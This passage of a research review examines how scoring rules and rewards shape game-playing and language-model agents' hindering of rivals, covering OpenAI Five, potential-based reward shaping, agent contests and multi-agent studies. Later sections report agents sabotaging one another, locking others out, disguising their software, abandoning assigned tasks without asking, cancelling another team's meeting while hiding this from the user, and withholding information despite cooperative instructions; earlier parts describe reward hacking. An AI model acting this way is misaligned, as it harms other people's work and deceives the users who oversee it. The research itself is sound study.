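The models also differed, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same model can have different preference weights in different tasks. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 on simple choices about dividing money or supporting environmental causes, and on three games in which players decide how much to contribute to a common good or take from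 a shared resource.

The formula gives the model's own payoff a weight of 1 − a and its partner's payoff a weight of a, so k = −a/(1 − a). For all three models, a was about one half in the simple choices, which makes k about −1. In the games, both a and k were close to zero. The fit allowed for mistakes, short-sightedness and a tendency to repeat earlier moves, so poor play is less likely to explain the difference. However, a cannot be negative, so hostility could appear only in a separate term for inequality, which was close to zero.

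In the simple choices, as in neuralFOMO, models picked from a list of payoffs, but here they chose benevolently. The list format therefore doesn't explain why so many neuralFOMO models chose B. The competitive setting is a more likely reason, although nobody has tested this by giving the same models the M1 options without mentioning an evaluation.

Instructions had a large effect in Abels and colleagues' games. The average estimate of a was 0.05 for models told to care only about their own payoff and 0.93 for models told to care only about the other player's. A prompt that implies a ranking could plausibly shift k in the other direction.

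Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, found large differences even between copies of one model. They gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B different attitudes to risk and had them search in pairs for rewards. The agents gave their partner's outcome an average weight of 0.21, compared with 0.34 for people, but 42% gave it a weight of zero or less. Partners shared all gains and losses equally, so these agents could not have been trying to get ahead of their partners.

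Small changes in presentation can matter as much as the payoffs. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), 14 models faced realistic dilemmas in which self-interest conflicts with the common good. Adding explicit payoffs to the descriptions reduced the share of choices that were best for everyone by 10.6 percentage points. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models almost always cooperated when the options were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect", but played a noisy mixture of the two options when they were labelled "Circle" and "Square".

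*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested whether models respond to the size of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive amount also multiplies every value of U by that amount, so an agent with a fixed k should choose as before. But the cooperation rates of five commercial models changed substantially with the scale. A k estimated from PillagerBench might therefore not hold even in the same game if every mushroom were worth ten times as many points.

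## Rewards and scoring rules that only partly track winning

How much an agent gains by hindering a rival depends partly on the reward it was trained on and the rule that scores its games. The aim of most team games is to win, but agents often struggle to learn from a reward for winning alone. Designers therefore add proxy rewards for things that usually help, such as collecting gold or damaging an opponent. An agent trained this way may keep doing these things when they no longer help it win.

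Nobody trained the PillagerBench agents on their games, so the clearest examples of proxy rewards come from older systems that learned a game from scratch by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program plays many games, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

### Why a win is hard to learn from

The result of a game comes only at the end and doesn't show which actions caused it. In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's bases, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that its system made about 20,000 decisions per game. If a team plays well for 40 minutes and then loses through one mistake, training on the result alone discourages the good play along with the mistake.

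Delay further weakens the reward for winning, because training algorithms usually multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues used a γ of 0.99 for agents that played capture the flag and made 15 decisions a second. A reward 20 seconds away counted for about 5% of its value, and at the start of a five-minute game the final result counted for almost nothing. Agents that received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no other reward learned nothing.

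In a small Dota 2 experiment, Berner and colleagues successfully trained an agent with a reward for the result alone. They set the discount factor to give a time horizon of about an hour, compared with three minutes in the version with proxy rewards. The agent reached a rating of 155, on a scale where random play gets 0, a simple scripted player about 100, and the version that later beat the world champions 254. It needed far more training than the version with proxy rewards to reach a given level, and it seemed weaker early in a game than in the fights near the end. The longer horizon may explain why this agent learned and the capture-the-flag agents did not, although the games and training methods also differed.

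Proxy rewards give more frequent feedback, but they can add up to more than the reward for winning. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which trains agents for a small real-time strategy game, gives an agent 10 points for winning, -10 for losing, 1 for each resource harvested, 4 for each combat unit produced and 1 for each valid attack. Without discounting, an agent that loses but makes 21 more attacks than the winner receives a higher total if everything else is equal. *Gym-μRTS* acknowledges that other good behaviour can earn more than winning. The designers avoided a much larger reward for winning because very large rewards reportedly make training less reliable.

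### OpenAI Five

Berner and colleagues trained OpenAI Five, which beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0 in April 2019. They wrote its reward function at the start of the project, using their own knowledge of the game, and changed it little afterwards.

| Event | Reward | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
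| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gained it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer |
| A "deny" | 0.15 | The hero who made it |

The −0.6 reward for a kill offset part of the rewards for the gold and experience that a kill also brings, which kept the total from becoming too large. The reward for a "deny" directly rewarded hindering the enemy. In Dota 2, a player denies by finishing off one of the team's own minor units so that the enemy gets less for it.

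A barracks was worth more than the game itself, at least on paper. Berner and colleagues reduced this problem by shrinking every reward except the one for winning as the game went on, multiplying it by

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the start. After 30 minutes, a barracks was worth about 1.3, and after 45 minutes about 0.6, while a win was still worth 5. Their stated reason was different. Heroes become so much more powerful during a game that the late rewards would otherwise have swamped the early ones.

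The other two adjustments concern teammates and opponents. Let ρ_i be the reward that hero i earns for its own actions and ρ̄ the average over its team of five. Berner and colleagues calculated

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

where τ is the "team spirit". At τ = 0, each hero cares only about its own reward. At τ = 1, all five share everything equally. The designers wanted heroes who played for the team, but sharing has a drawback early in training, because a hero then receives rewards for things it had no part in. They started τ at 0.3, so that the heroes could first learn to fight individually, and raised it to 1 over the course of training.

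They also subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes, ρ̄_enemy. Putting the two adjustments together gives

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄ − ρ̄_enemy

This subtraction makes the rewards zero-sum, like the game, and immediately rewards a team for hindering its enemy. If an enemy hero misses out on 100 gold, the enemy team's rewards fall by 0.6 in total, or 0.12 on average. Each of the five heroes on the other side then receives 0.12 more. Their combined gain of 0.6 equals what they would have received for collecting 100 gold themselves. Without the subtraction, training could have reinforced keeping gold from the enemy only through its effect on later fights and on the result.

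For a single hero, the worth of hindering depended on team spirit. Suppose a hero can either collect some gold or stop an enemy from collecting the same amount. Collecting it raises the hero's reward by a share (1 − τ) + τ/5 of the gold's value, and stopping the enemy raises it by a fifth. The weight on the rival's gain, k, is therefore

k = 0.2 / (1 − 0.8τ)

The value of hindering relative to collecting gold is 0.2 when the team spirit τ is 0, about 0.26 when τ is 0.3, and 1 when τ is 1. A selfish hero had little reason to spend time on hindering, since its four teammates got most of the benefit. As Berner and colleagues raised the team spirit, this relative value rose until hindering was worth as much as collecting gold, just as a point denied counts as much as a point scored towards a team's margin.

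### Agents that learned their own rewards

Jaderberg and colleagues let the training process adjust the rewards for agents that played capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. A player scores by taking the flag from the opposing team's base and carrying it home, if its own team's flag is still there. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

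The game's own points system only partly matches this aim. It gives a player 6 points for capturing the flag, 5 when a teammate does, 2 for tagging an opponent who has the flag, and 1 for tagging any other opponent. An agent trained on these points has an incentive to chase opponents, but nobody on its team loses points when the opponents capture a flag.

Jaderberg and colleagues replaced the points with weights on 13 events, including captures by either side, and trained 30 agents that each had their own weights. Each agent learned to collect as much of its own weighted reward as it could, but the weights themselves were selected only for winning. If an agent seemed likely to lose to another, it copied the other's behaviour and weights, and the training process then occasionally raised or lowered a copied weight by 20%. Weights that helped agents win therefore spread through the group.

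The agents' reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later shrank. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. Towards the end of training, the agents also spent more time defending their own base. Selection for winning thus led to more weight on stopping the other side, at least once the agents could already score.

However, the designers had fixed whether each event's weight was positive or negative, because changes of 20% can never reverse a sign. Training could adjust how much an opposing capture mattered, but it could not lead an agent to treat one as good or a tag as bad. The agents' opponents also kept getting better at scoring, which may have made defence more useful than it would have been against a fixed opponent.

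Jaderberg and colleagues also tested pairs of agents in a version of the game without opponents, where hindering is impossible, and the agents with learned weights scored more. Agents trained in a group on the standard Quake points captured 14 flags per match, while similar agents with learned weights captured 23. The full system, which also had a better memory for events at different timescales, captured 37.

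### Rewards that leave the best strategy unchanged

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved which proxy rewards can't lead a lone agent away from its original aim.

The danger comes from rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly. Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that moves along a short row of positions towards a goal with a reward of 100, and loses 1 for each move. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. The bicycle can then gain 1 each time it goes forward and back, so it never needs to reach the goal. This happened in a 1998 experiment, where a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for driving towards its goal but not penalised for driving away rode in circles around the starting point. Course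 slides from Brown University (2024) give a similar example from football, in which a robot rewarded for getting the ball vibrated against it and never tried to score.

Ng and colleagues' solution is to give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to pay the agent for changes in it:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here F is the added reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, and γ is the training algorithm's discount factor. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each position, the bonus adds 3 to the reward for a move forward and subtracts 3 from the reward for a move back. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus.

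Over a whole game, nearly all the added rewards cancel. With no discounting (γ = 1), the total is

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the start and s_T the end. The theorem requires the potential to be zero at the end of the game, so the total is always −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. With discounting, the same cancellation gives the same total. Every strategy's reward changes by the same amount, and a strategy that was best before the change is still best after it.

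The potential can still speed up learning a great deal. A good potential is an estimate of the reward the agent can expect from each situation onwards, so the agent finds out within a step or two whether a move improved its prospects, instead of waiting until the end of the game.

By the same theorem, any added reward that doesn't have this form changes the best strategy in at least one environment. It may do no harm in a particular game, but the designer has no general guarantee of that.

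### Bonuses for points and for sabotage

A plain bonus for each point scored in Mushroom War does not satisfy the theorem, because the agent keeps the bonuses when the game ends. The number of points collected so far could serve as the potential, since each mushroom raises it by one, but the potential has to return to zero at the end of the game. A potential-based reward would therefore subtract all the bonuses at that point.

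Suppose a team gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If it only harvests, it averages 15 points and wins 40% of its games, for an average reward of −0.2. If it also raids, it averages 12 points but wins 55%, for a better average reward of +0.1. Adding a bonus of 0.2 per point raises the average reward to 2.8 for harvesting and 2.5 for raiding, so training favours the plan that loses more often. Any bonus above 0.1 per point has this effect. A potential-based version would pay the same 0.2 per point during the game and then deduct the total at the end, which is 3 for a team that finished with 15 points. This restores the original averages of −0.2 and +0.1.

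A plain bonus for sabotage can go wrong in the same way as the bicycle's bonus. If a team receives 0.2 for every mushroom block it breaks in the rival's area, it can break a block, wait for it to grow back and break it again. The team might receive a large reward this way even against *do_nothing*, which never harvests its mushrooms. To avoid this, a designer could make the potential fall by 0.2 for each block standing in the rival's area. The team would then gain 0.2 when it broke a block and lose 0.2 when the block grew back.

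Subtracting the rival's rewards, as OpenAI did, doesn't solve the problem either, because a zero-sum bonus on the margin still rewards a team for winning by more. In the earlier example of a team with a two-point lead, harvesting gave an expected margin of 2 and a 75% chance of winning, while a raid gave an expected margin of 1.5 and a certain win. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the expected reward is 1 for raiding and 0.5 for harvesting. If the team also receives a bonus of more than 1 for each point of its final margin, harvesting has the higher expected reward.

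Berner and colleagues say that they modelled their reward loosely on potentials but that the theorem's guarantees do not apply. One reason is that a hero received a reward for gaining gold and kept that reward after spending or losing the gold.

### Added rewards when several agents learn

In a game with several players, each player's best strategy depends on what the others do, so the theorem needs a different form. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based rewards leave a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by switching strategy alone. The proof uses the same cancellation. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the added rewards change the value of every strategy available to a player by the same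 amount, so the player's best reply stays the same. This holds even if only some players receive added rewards, or if each has a different potential.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved both halves of the theorem for games with any number of players, whether or not the game is zero-sum. Added rewards that are not potential-based may, in some games, create an equilibrium that the original game did not have.

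But a game can have several equilibria, and added rewards can affect which one the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with two agents in a small coordination game. The first agent could choose a safe option worth 9. Otherwise, each agent chose one of two actions, and they received 10 if their choices matched and −10 if they didn't. Devlin and Kudenko ran each version for 100,000 games and repeated it 100 times.

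| Added reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To coordinate for 10 in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favoured coordinating | To coordinate for 10 in every case |
| Potential that favoured failing to coordinate | To take the safe 9 |
| Plain bonuses that favoured failing to coordinate | To fail to coordinate, for −10 |

The misleading potential lowered the agents' score by one point per game because it led them to a worse equilibrium, but it couldn't make them settle on a result that wasn't an equilibrium. The plain bonuses could, and the agents learned to give up the safe option and then fail to coordinate. They received a bonus of 10 for giving up the safe option and 30 for failing to coordinate, which left them with 30 after the loss of 10. Coordinating would have given them a total of 20, and playing safe would have given them 9.

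Which equilibrium the players reach matters less in a two-player zero-sum game, because each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. Teammates who learn separately can still get stuck in a poor equilibrium. For example, two teammates in Mushroom War might both learn to clear slime, and neither would gain by changing its routine alone.

### Points only for defeating opponents

Language-model agents usually enter a contest without having been trained on its score, so the scoring rule affects them only through the prompt. The rule also determines which results count as good. Three contests from 2025 and 2026 differ in how much their rules reward hindering others.

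Hindering is essential in Team Deathmatch, the game in the October 2026 benchmark *MARL-BattleGrounds*. Two teams of up to five characters fight in an arena with obstacles. A team gets one point for killing an opposing character, or two if the victim is in the Red Zone, the strip at the victim's end of the arena. Dead characters soon return. The first team to reach 20 points wins if it is ahead, and the game is a draw if neither team has won after 300 turns.

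There is nothing to harvest, so a team can score only by attacking its opponents. It can't win by taking a lead and then hiding, because an unfinished game is a draw whatever the score. A team can still divide its effort between attacking and protecting its own members from being killed. Protecting them denies the opponents points but doesn't score any.

The official reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. To train their own agents, the designers added rewards for kills, damage and useful healing, and penalties for deaths. In early versions that rewarded all healing, the team's healer mostly healed allies already at full health. In versions without penalties connected to the Red Zone, teams learned to hide at home.

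Some risk of this kind remains in the final version. An agent receives 0.001 for each health point of damage, so 1,000 points of damage are worth as much as a win. Opponents can heal and respawn, so only the length of the game limits the damage an agent can do. After long training, this didn't stop the agents from winning. The best won 579 of 600 games against scripted opponents that had beaten it earlier in training.

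The designers chose which version of each agent to enter in the tournament by its average margin in test games. They also checked kills and deaths, because a team that avoids fighting can have a deceptively good margin. A team that hides and loses 0–3 has a better margin than one that fights and loses 12–20.

Among the nine systems in the first tournament, those with higher ratings did not kill any faster, but they died less often, stayed closer together and healed the teammates who needed it. This suggests that the stronger teams were better mainly at denying their opponents points. The designers treat these patterns as exploratory because they had only nine systems to compare on 138 measures.

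They also tested whether agents trained on the added rewards would take risks when only a win counts. In eight scenarios, a team starts in a nearly lost position and has between 5 and 10 turns to win, which is possible in every scenario. The nine systems won 23 of 18,432 attempts, no better than random play. The added rewards may have made the trained agents too cautious, but the positions may also have been too hard, since the scripted players, which had never trained on any reward, failed as well.

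One language model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, played as a team, controlling all five characters. It won none of its 90 games against the nine systems, losing 77 and drawing 13. It killed five opponents in total, while its own characters died an average of 10.8 times per game. Of its 62,629 replies, 99.97% were legal moves, so it could follow the rules. But it used its characters' basic abilities (attacks for everyone except the healer) only 31 times per game, compared with 271 for its opponents.

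The team lost to every opponent by an average of at least 14.2 points per game. It had 10.8 deaths per game, and at least three of them must have happened in its own Red Zone, where deaths count double. Its characters stood more than twice as far apart as their opponents did, and no two ever shared a kill.

This passive play doesn't show that the model was unwilling to hurt its opponents. The model ran with its reasoning mode switched off and no memory of earlier turns, and it had to choose each character's move using about 4,000 tokens of rules and coordinates. A character can attack only when an opponent is within reach, and a team that doesn't plan its movements will seldom get close enough. The prompt may also have encouraged caution, because it describes scoring as what a death gives the opponent and never directly as what a kill earns. The designers present the result as a demonstration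 that language models can play the game, and they recommend testing larger models with reasoning and memory.

### Points for attacking and for staying online

A security contest from October 2025 rewarded teams both for harming the opponent and for keeping their own system running. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform that hosts such contests. Each team defended one computer while trying to break into the other team's identical one. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and both teams used Claude Sonnet 4.

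The team with more points won. A team could earn up to 300 points by attacking (100 for a first "flag" hidden on the opponent's machine and 200 for a second) and up to 200 for keeping its own service available.

Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. The most common result was 200–200, with both services running and no flags captured. Of the 11 matches with a winner, only three were decided by a captured flag. The other eight went to the team that kept its own service running better. In one of these, neither side captured a flag and the result was 143–85.

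A successful attack did not always bring a win. One team captured a flag for 100 points but lost 100 for availability, and the match ended 200–200. The only team to capture both flags scored just 50 for availability but still won 350–100.

Capturing a flag takes no points from the victim, so the attack points reward a team's own success. Since the higher total wins, a team would also benefit from lowering its opponent's availability score. As in PillagerBench, a point lost by the opponent helps a team as much as a point gained. However, Balassone and colleagues told the agents not to shut down services or destroy systems, which ruled out the most direct form of sabotage even though the scoring rule would have rewarded it. An agent that obeyed might have looked indifferent to its opponent's score, whatever it would have done without the restriction.

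Protecting a system could also lower a team's score. Of the 46 teams (two in each match), 25 repaired at least one weakness in their system, but only 11 of those kept their service fully available throughout. Some repairs interrupted the service, and some teams broke it in other ways. A team that defended too aggressively could lose a match even if no attack on it succeeded.

These results provide little evidence about how a model would choose between attacking and protecting itself. Each team had two agents working at the same time, one told to attack and the other to defend, so unlike a Minecraft raider, neither agent had to give up one activity for the other.

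### Points only for one's own balance

Vending-Bench Arena, a contest run by Andon Labs, is at the other extreme. Language-model agents run competing vending machines, and each agent is scored only on its own balance. Reducing a rival's balance doesn't improve an agent's score unless it also brings that agent money, so k is 0.

An agent can still have good reasons to hurt its rivals. Suppose two agents run vending machines and buy drinks for $1 each, and 100 customers a day buy from the cheaper machine or split evenly if prices are equal. If both agents charge $3, each makes a profit of $100 a day. An agent that cuts its price to $2.90 takes all the customers and makes $190, while its rival makes nothing. A pure score-maximiser would make the same price cut, even though the rival's loss looks like sabotage.

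If the rival responds and the price war ends at $1.10, each makes $5 a day, so both would do better by agreeing to charge $3. Breaking the agreement gains $90 on the first day but loses $95 on every day of the price war that follows, so it is worthwhile only near the end of the contest or if the rival is unlikely to respond.

An agent trying to maximise its lead would gain nothing from the agreement, because its lead is zero whether both sides make $100 or $5. It would also pay $10 to cost its rival $50, which an agent trying to maximise only its own balance would not do. Undercutting fits either aim, so it reveals less about an agent's objective than a costly act that brings in no customers.

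Publishing the final balances side by side can blur this distinction. A model that expects to be ranked may try to finish ahead of the others even if its instructions mention only its own balance. The neuralFOMO prompt was similarly ambiguous.

### Comparing the contests

The table sets the three contests beside Mushroom War.

| Contest | What earns points | What it is worth to lower the rival's score by one point |
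|---|---|---|
| Mushroom War | Harvesting mushrooms | As much as scoring a point, if the margin counts |
| Team Deathmatch | Killing opposing characters | It keeps the rival from reaching 20, but brings the team no closer to 20 itself |
| Security contest | Capturing flags and keeping one's own service running | As much as scoring a point, but the instructions forbade the most direct way |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Making a profit | Nothing, unless it increases one's own profit |

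A rule can reward agents for hindering their rivals without producing much hindering. Team Deathmatch rewarded it the most, but the Qwen team hardly attacked. In the security contest, a captured flag was worth at least half of the full availability score, but most matches ended without a capture.

These cases can't show how much the rule affects behaviour, because too much else differs. Qwen3.5-9B is a small model that had to coordinate five characters without memory. Claude Sonnet 4 is a much stronger model, and one of its two agents had explicit orders to attack. Hindering a rival also takes different skills in each contest. Lowering a price takes a single decision, but killing an opponent in Team Deathmatch usually takes several characters acting together. A stronger model might therefore hinder its rivals more under every rule because it is better at doing so.

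A fairer test would keep the game, model and scaffold the same and change only the scoring rule. In Mushroom War, researchers could tell one group of agents to score as many points as possible, a second to win by the largest margin, and a third simply to win. Under the first rule, an agent would have reason to raid only to make its later harvests easier, so any other raids would need another explanation. The second and third rules should lead to different choices mainly when a team is far ahead or behind, if the agents can see the score.

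Researchers would also need to know what the model can do. They could tell a fourth group to deny the rival as many points as possible, and a fifth to harvest without leaving its own area. If a model raids badly even when raiding is its only task, then a low count of successful raids under the other rules is weak evidence of what it was trying to do.

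## Hindering others when no score rewards it

Language-model agents sometimes hinder each other when nobody keeps score, and some hold back in games whose rules call for sabotage. How much agents sabotage each other in a game like Mushroom War may therefore depend on more than how much a raid is worth.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a conflict between three copies of the same Claude model. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and a fourth machine held an application's Python backend. Anthropic told each copy to convert this backend to a different programming language, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Each model did 120 runs of four hours each. The experiment was based on behaviour Anthropic had seen in real use.

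The agents got no points for stopping each other, but all the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them while protecting their own work. The attacks became more aggressive over time. Agents shut down each other's programs, blocked each other's access and disguised their own software as something harmless or as another agent's.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs never settled. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs (about 118 of 120). Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents that reached a truce often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide.

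The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner.

Some truces also had a clear winner. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test which language ran the application best and keep that version. In one of these runs, the agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and it won. The truce ended the sabotage, but the other two agents gave up their assigned conversions without asking the people who had assigned them.

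Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they did not consider what the other agents were trying to do. An agent that interprets another agent's changes as an attack is likely to retaliate. If it realises that the other agent has a different instruction, it has a reason to talk to that agent instead of retaliating.

### Sabotage as a means to a task

The agents in this experiment had a practical reason for sabotage. Only one version of the backend could be in use, so an agent could not finish its job while the others kept replacing its version with theirs. Even an agent that did not care how the others fared (k = 0) would have had this reason. A raid in Mushroom War is different, because breaking the rival's mushrooms does not help a team harvest its own.

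The truces also suggest that harming each other was not a goal in itself for the agents. If it had been, learning that the others had different instructions would have given them no reason to stop. A stronger test would give three agents compatible tasks on the same machine and check whether they still interfered with each other.

In *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents damaged the work of others without provocation. The paper tested 17 models on 268 tasks that each needed something another task was already using, such as disk space, a graphics card or a meeting room. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the other task failed. One agent that needed a room for eight people cancelled another team's regular meeting, then reported the booking to its user without mentioning the cancellation.

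This was often deliberate. The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in 68.5% of those they went on to interfere with the other task on purpose. The rate of deliberate interference also depended on the kind of conflict:

| Kind of conflict | Runs with deliberate interference |
|---|---|
| Both tasks need the same exclusive name or address, such as a file path | 84.0% |
| The other task holds a lock or reservation | 52.5% |
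| The tasks can share the resource, but more slowly | 27.3% |

Agents interfered least when they could make some progress without interfering, as one would expect if they were mainly trying to remove an obstacle. Visibility may also matter, because an agent can overlook a slowdown more easily than an error message. A lock also blocks a task completely, but it indicates that someone else is using the resource, which may explain the lower rate of interference.

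Asking the agents to avoid affecting existing work reduced deliberate interference by only about 7 percentage points, to 49.9% of runs. Telling them that they could stop other programs if necessary raised it by about 8 points.

Agents can also settle such conflicts by negotiating. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents with separate tasks, deadlines and budgets negotiate for time on one shared machine and develop their own rules about who gets access. They can take turns because each agent needs the machine only for a while. Taking turns would not help agents that want the same backend written in three different languages.

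### Competitive pressure in debates

A prompt can make agents more hostile by telling them that only one can win. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 discuss questions over several rounds. In some debates, the prompt described the discussion as a zero-sum game with a single winner and warned that the loser would be "removed from the platform". It also told the agents that their first priority was to complete the task.

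A separate language model rated the answers for four behaviours: exaggerating one's own contribution, using alarmist or inflammatory language, belittling opponents, and flattering the judge or other agents. Ma and colleagues combined these ratings into an "over-competition" score. They also measured how often answers drifted off topic during a debate. They measured accuracy on questions with a known answer and, for open questions, checked the agents' factual claims against evidence from the web.

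| Task | Condition | Accuracy or factuality | Drift off topic | Over-competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult factual questions | Ordinary debate | 0.24 | 14.7% | 0.07 |
| | Threat of removal | 0.20 | 30.0% | 0.19 |
| | Threat and fair judge | 0.10 | 0% | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | Ordinary debate | 0.28 | 25.4% | 0.25 |
| | Threat of removal | 0.10 | 17.5% | 1.15 |
| | Threat and fair judge | 0.21 | 5.4% | 0.55 |
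| Persuasive essays | Ordinary debate | 0.50 | 14.7% | 0.27 |
| | Threat of removal | 0.26 | 80.7% | 1.18 |
| | Threat and fair judge | 0.36 | 9.1% | 0.71 |

The threat raised over-competition and lowered accuracy or factuality in all three tasks. The largest changes came in tasks without a single right answer, perhaps because an agent can do little to persuade others of a wrong answer when only one is right.

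The fair judge commented on the quality of each proposal after every round. This reduced over-competition and kept the debates on topic, but it also halved accuracy on the factual questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge discouraged the speculative answers that such hard questions need. Over-competition also fell when the agents judged each other by voting for the worst proposal, but as the debates went on, they increasingly used these votes to protect themselves by blaming opponents. A biased judge who favoured particular agents, whatever they wrote, mainly produced more flattery.

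The over-competition score is a poor measure of sabotage. Boasting was the most common response to the threat, followed by inflammatory language. Only belittling was clearly aimed at an opponent, and Ma and colleagues did not test whether it made that opponent's answers worse. The agents had no score to protect, but the prompt gave them a strong reason to finish ahead. Without that prompt, they showed little over-competition beyond some boasting.

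### Rivalry between teams

Rivalry between teams can make agents more cooperative. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested three small models in tournaments of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Under the payoffs given in the prompt, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets none. A player always earns more in a single round by defecting, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

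Six players, all running the same model, took part in each of three versions of the tournament. In one, there were no teams, and everyone played everyone else for the highest personal score. In another, there were two teams of three, and agents played only members of the other team, aiming for the highest team score. The combined version also had two teams, but agents played both team-mates and opponents and aimed for high team and personal scores. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

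| Model | No teams | Matches against the other team only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined version, mainly with their own team-mates. Playing only against the other team left Qwen3's cooperation almost unchanged and reduced Phi-4's. Cogito behaved differently, but it was the worst at answering questions about the game, so its choices may not reflect a strategy.

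The payoffs explain much of this. Two team-mates earn their team 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do, so cooperating with a team-mate always helps the team. Cooperating with an opponent always earns the team fewer points than defecting, so agents had a new reason to cooperate only when they could play their team-mates.

Qwen3 and Phi-4 also cooperated more in the first round of each match in the combined version, when the prompt hid the other player's identity. Some of this cooperation may have been a gamble that the other player was a team-mate, since two of an agent's five possible partners were.

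Belonging to a group made agents more hostile to outsiders in a simulated scientific conference. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had 50 agents submit papers and review their competitors' papers. Ten agents belonged to two alliances of five. A reviewer could sabotage a rival's paper by scoring it two levels too low, at a 1% risk of an audit and a temporary ban.

With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, alliance members whose goal was to get as many of the alliance's papers accepted as possible took 75% of their opportunities to sabotage outsiders, compared with only 12% for reviewers without an alliance. When Li and colleagues told members to count only their own papers, the members still sabotaged outsiders 39% of the time. Membership gave them no extra benefit under this goal, and a program that calculated the best choice did not sabotage more as a member. Qwen3.7-Flash showed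 a smaller difference, 26% for members against 15% for others. The prompts still told members about their alliance and their allies' papers, so the agents may have continued to protect their allies despite the instruction.

Most reviewers without allies held back from sabotage. With so many competitors, sabotaging one mostly benefits the others, so this restraint may have been a sensible response to a small benefit and a small risk.

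### Withholding free help

An agent can also hinder others by not helping them. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) studied a setting in which agents lost nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each needed four pieces of information. The agents started with different pieces, could request or send as many as they liked, and kept a copy of anything they sent.

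Each completed task earned $10,000 in simulated revenue for the agent that submitted it. Helping another agent earned nothing, but every agent had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. An agent that followed these instructions would answer every request, while one interested only in its own revenue had no reason either to help or to refuse.

A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161, or 79% as many. OpenAI's o3 completed 34 (17%), while the less capable o3-mini completed 103 (50%). Across the eight models in the study, general ability did not predict performance.

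Yadav and colleagues then separated ability from willingness to help by automating one part of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the ideal result, so it was clearly able to ask for information and submit its tasks. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached only 15%.

The notes that o3 wrote before acting are evidence that it withheld information on purpose. In 39.3% of them, it planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. o3 seems to have treated the task as a negotiation, which is different from wanting the other agents to fail.

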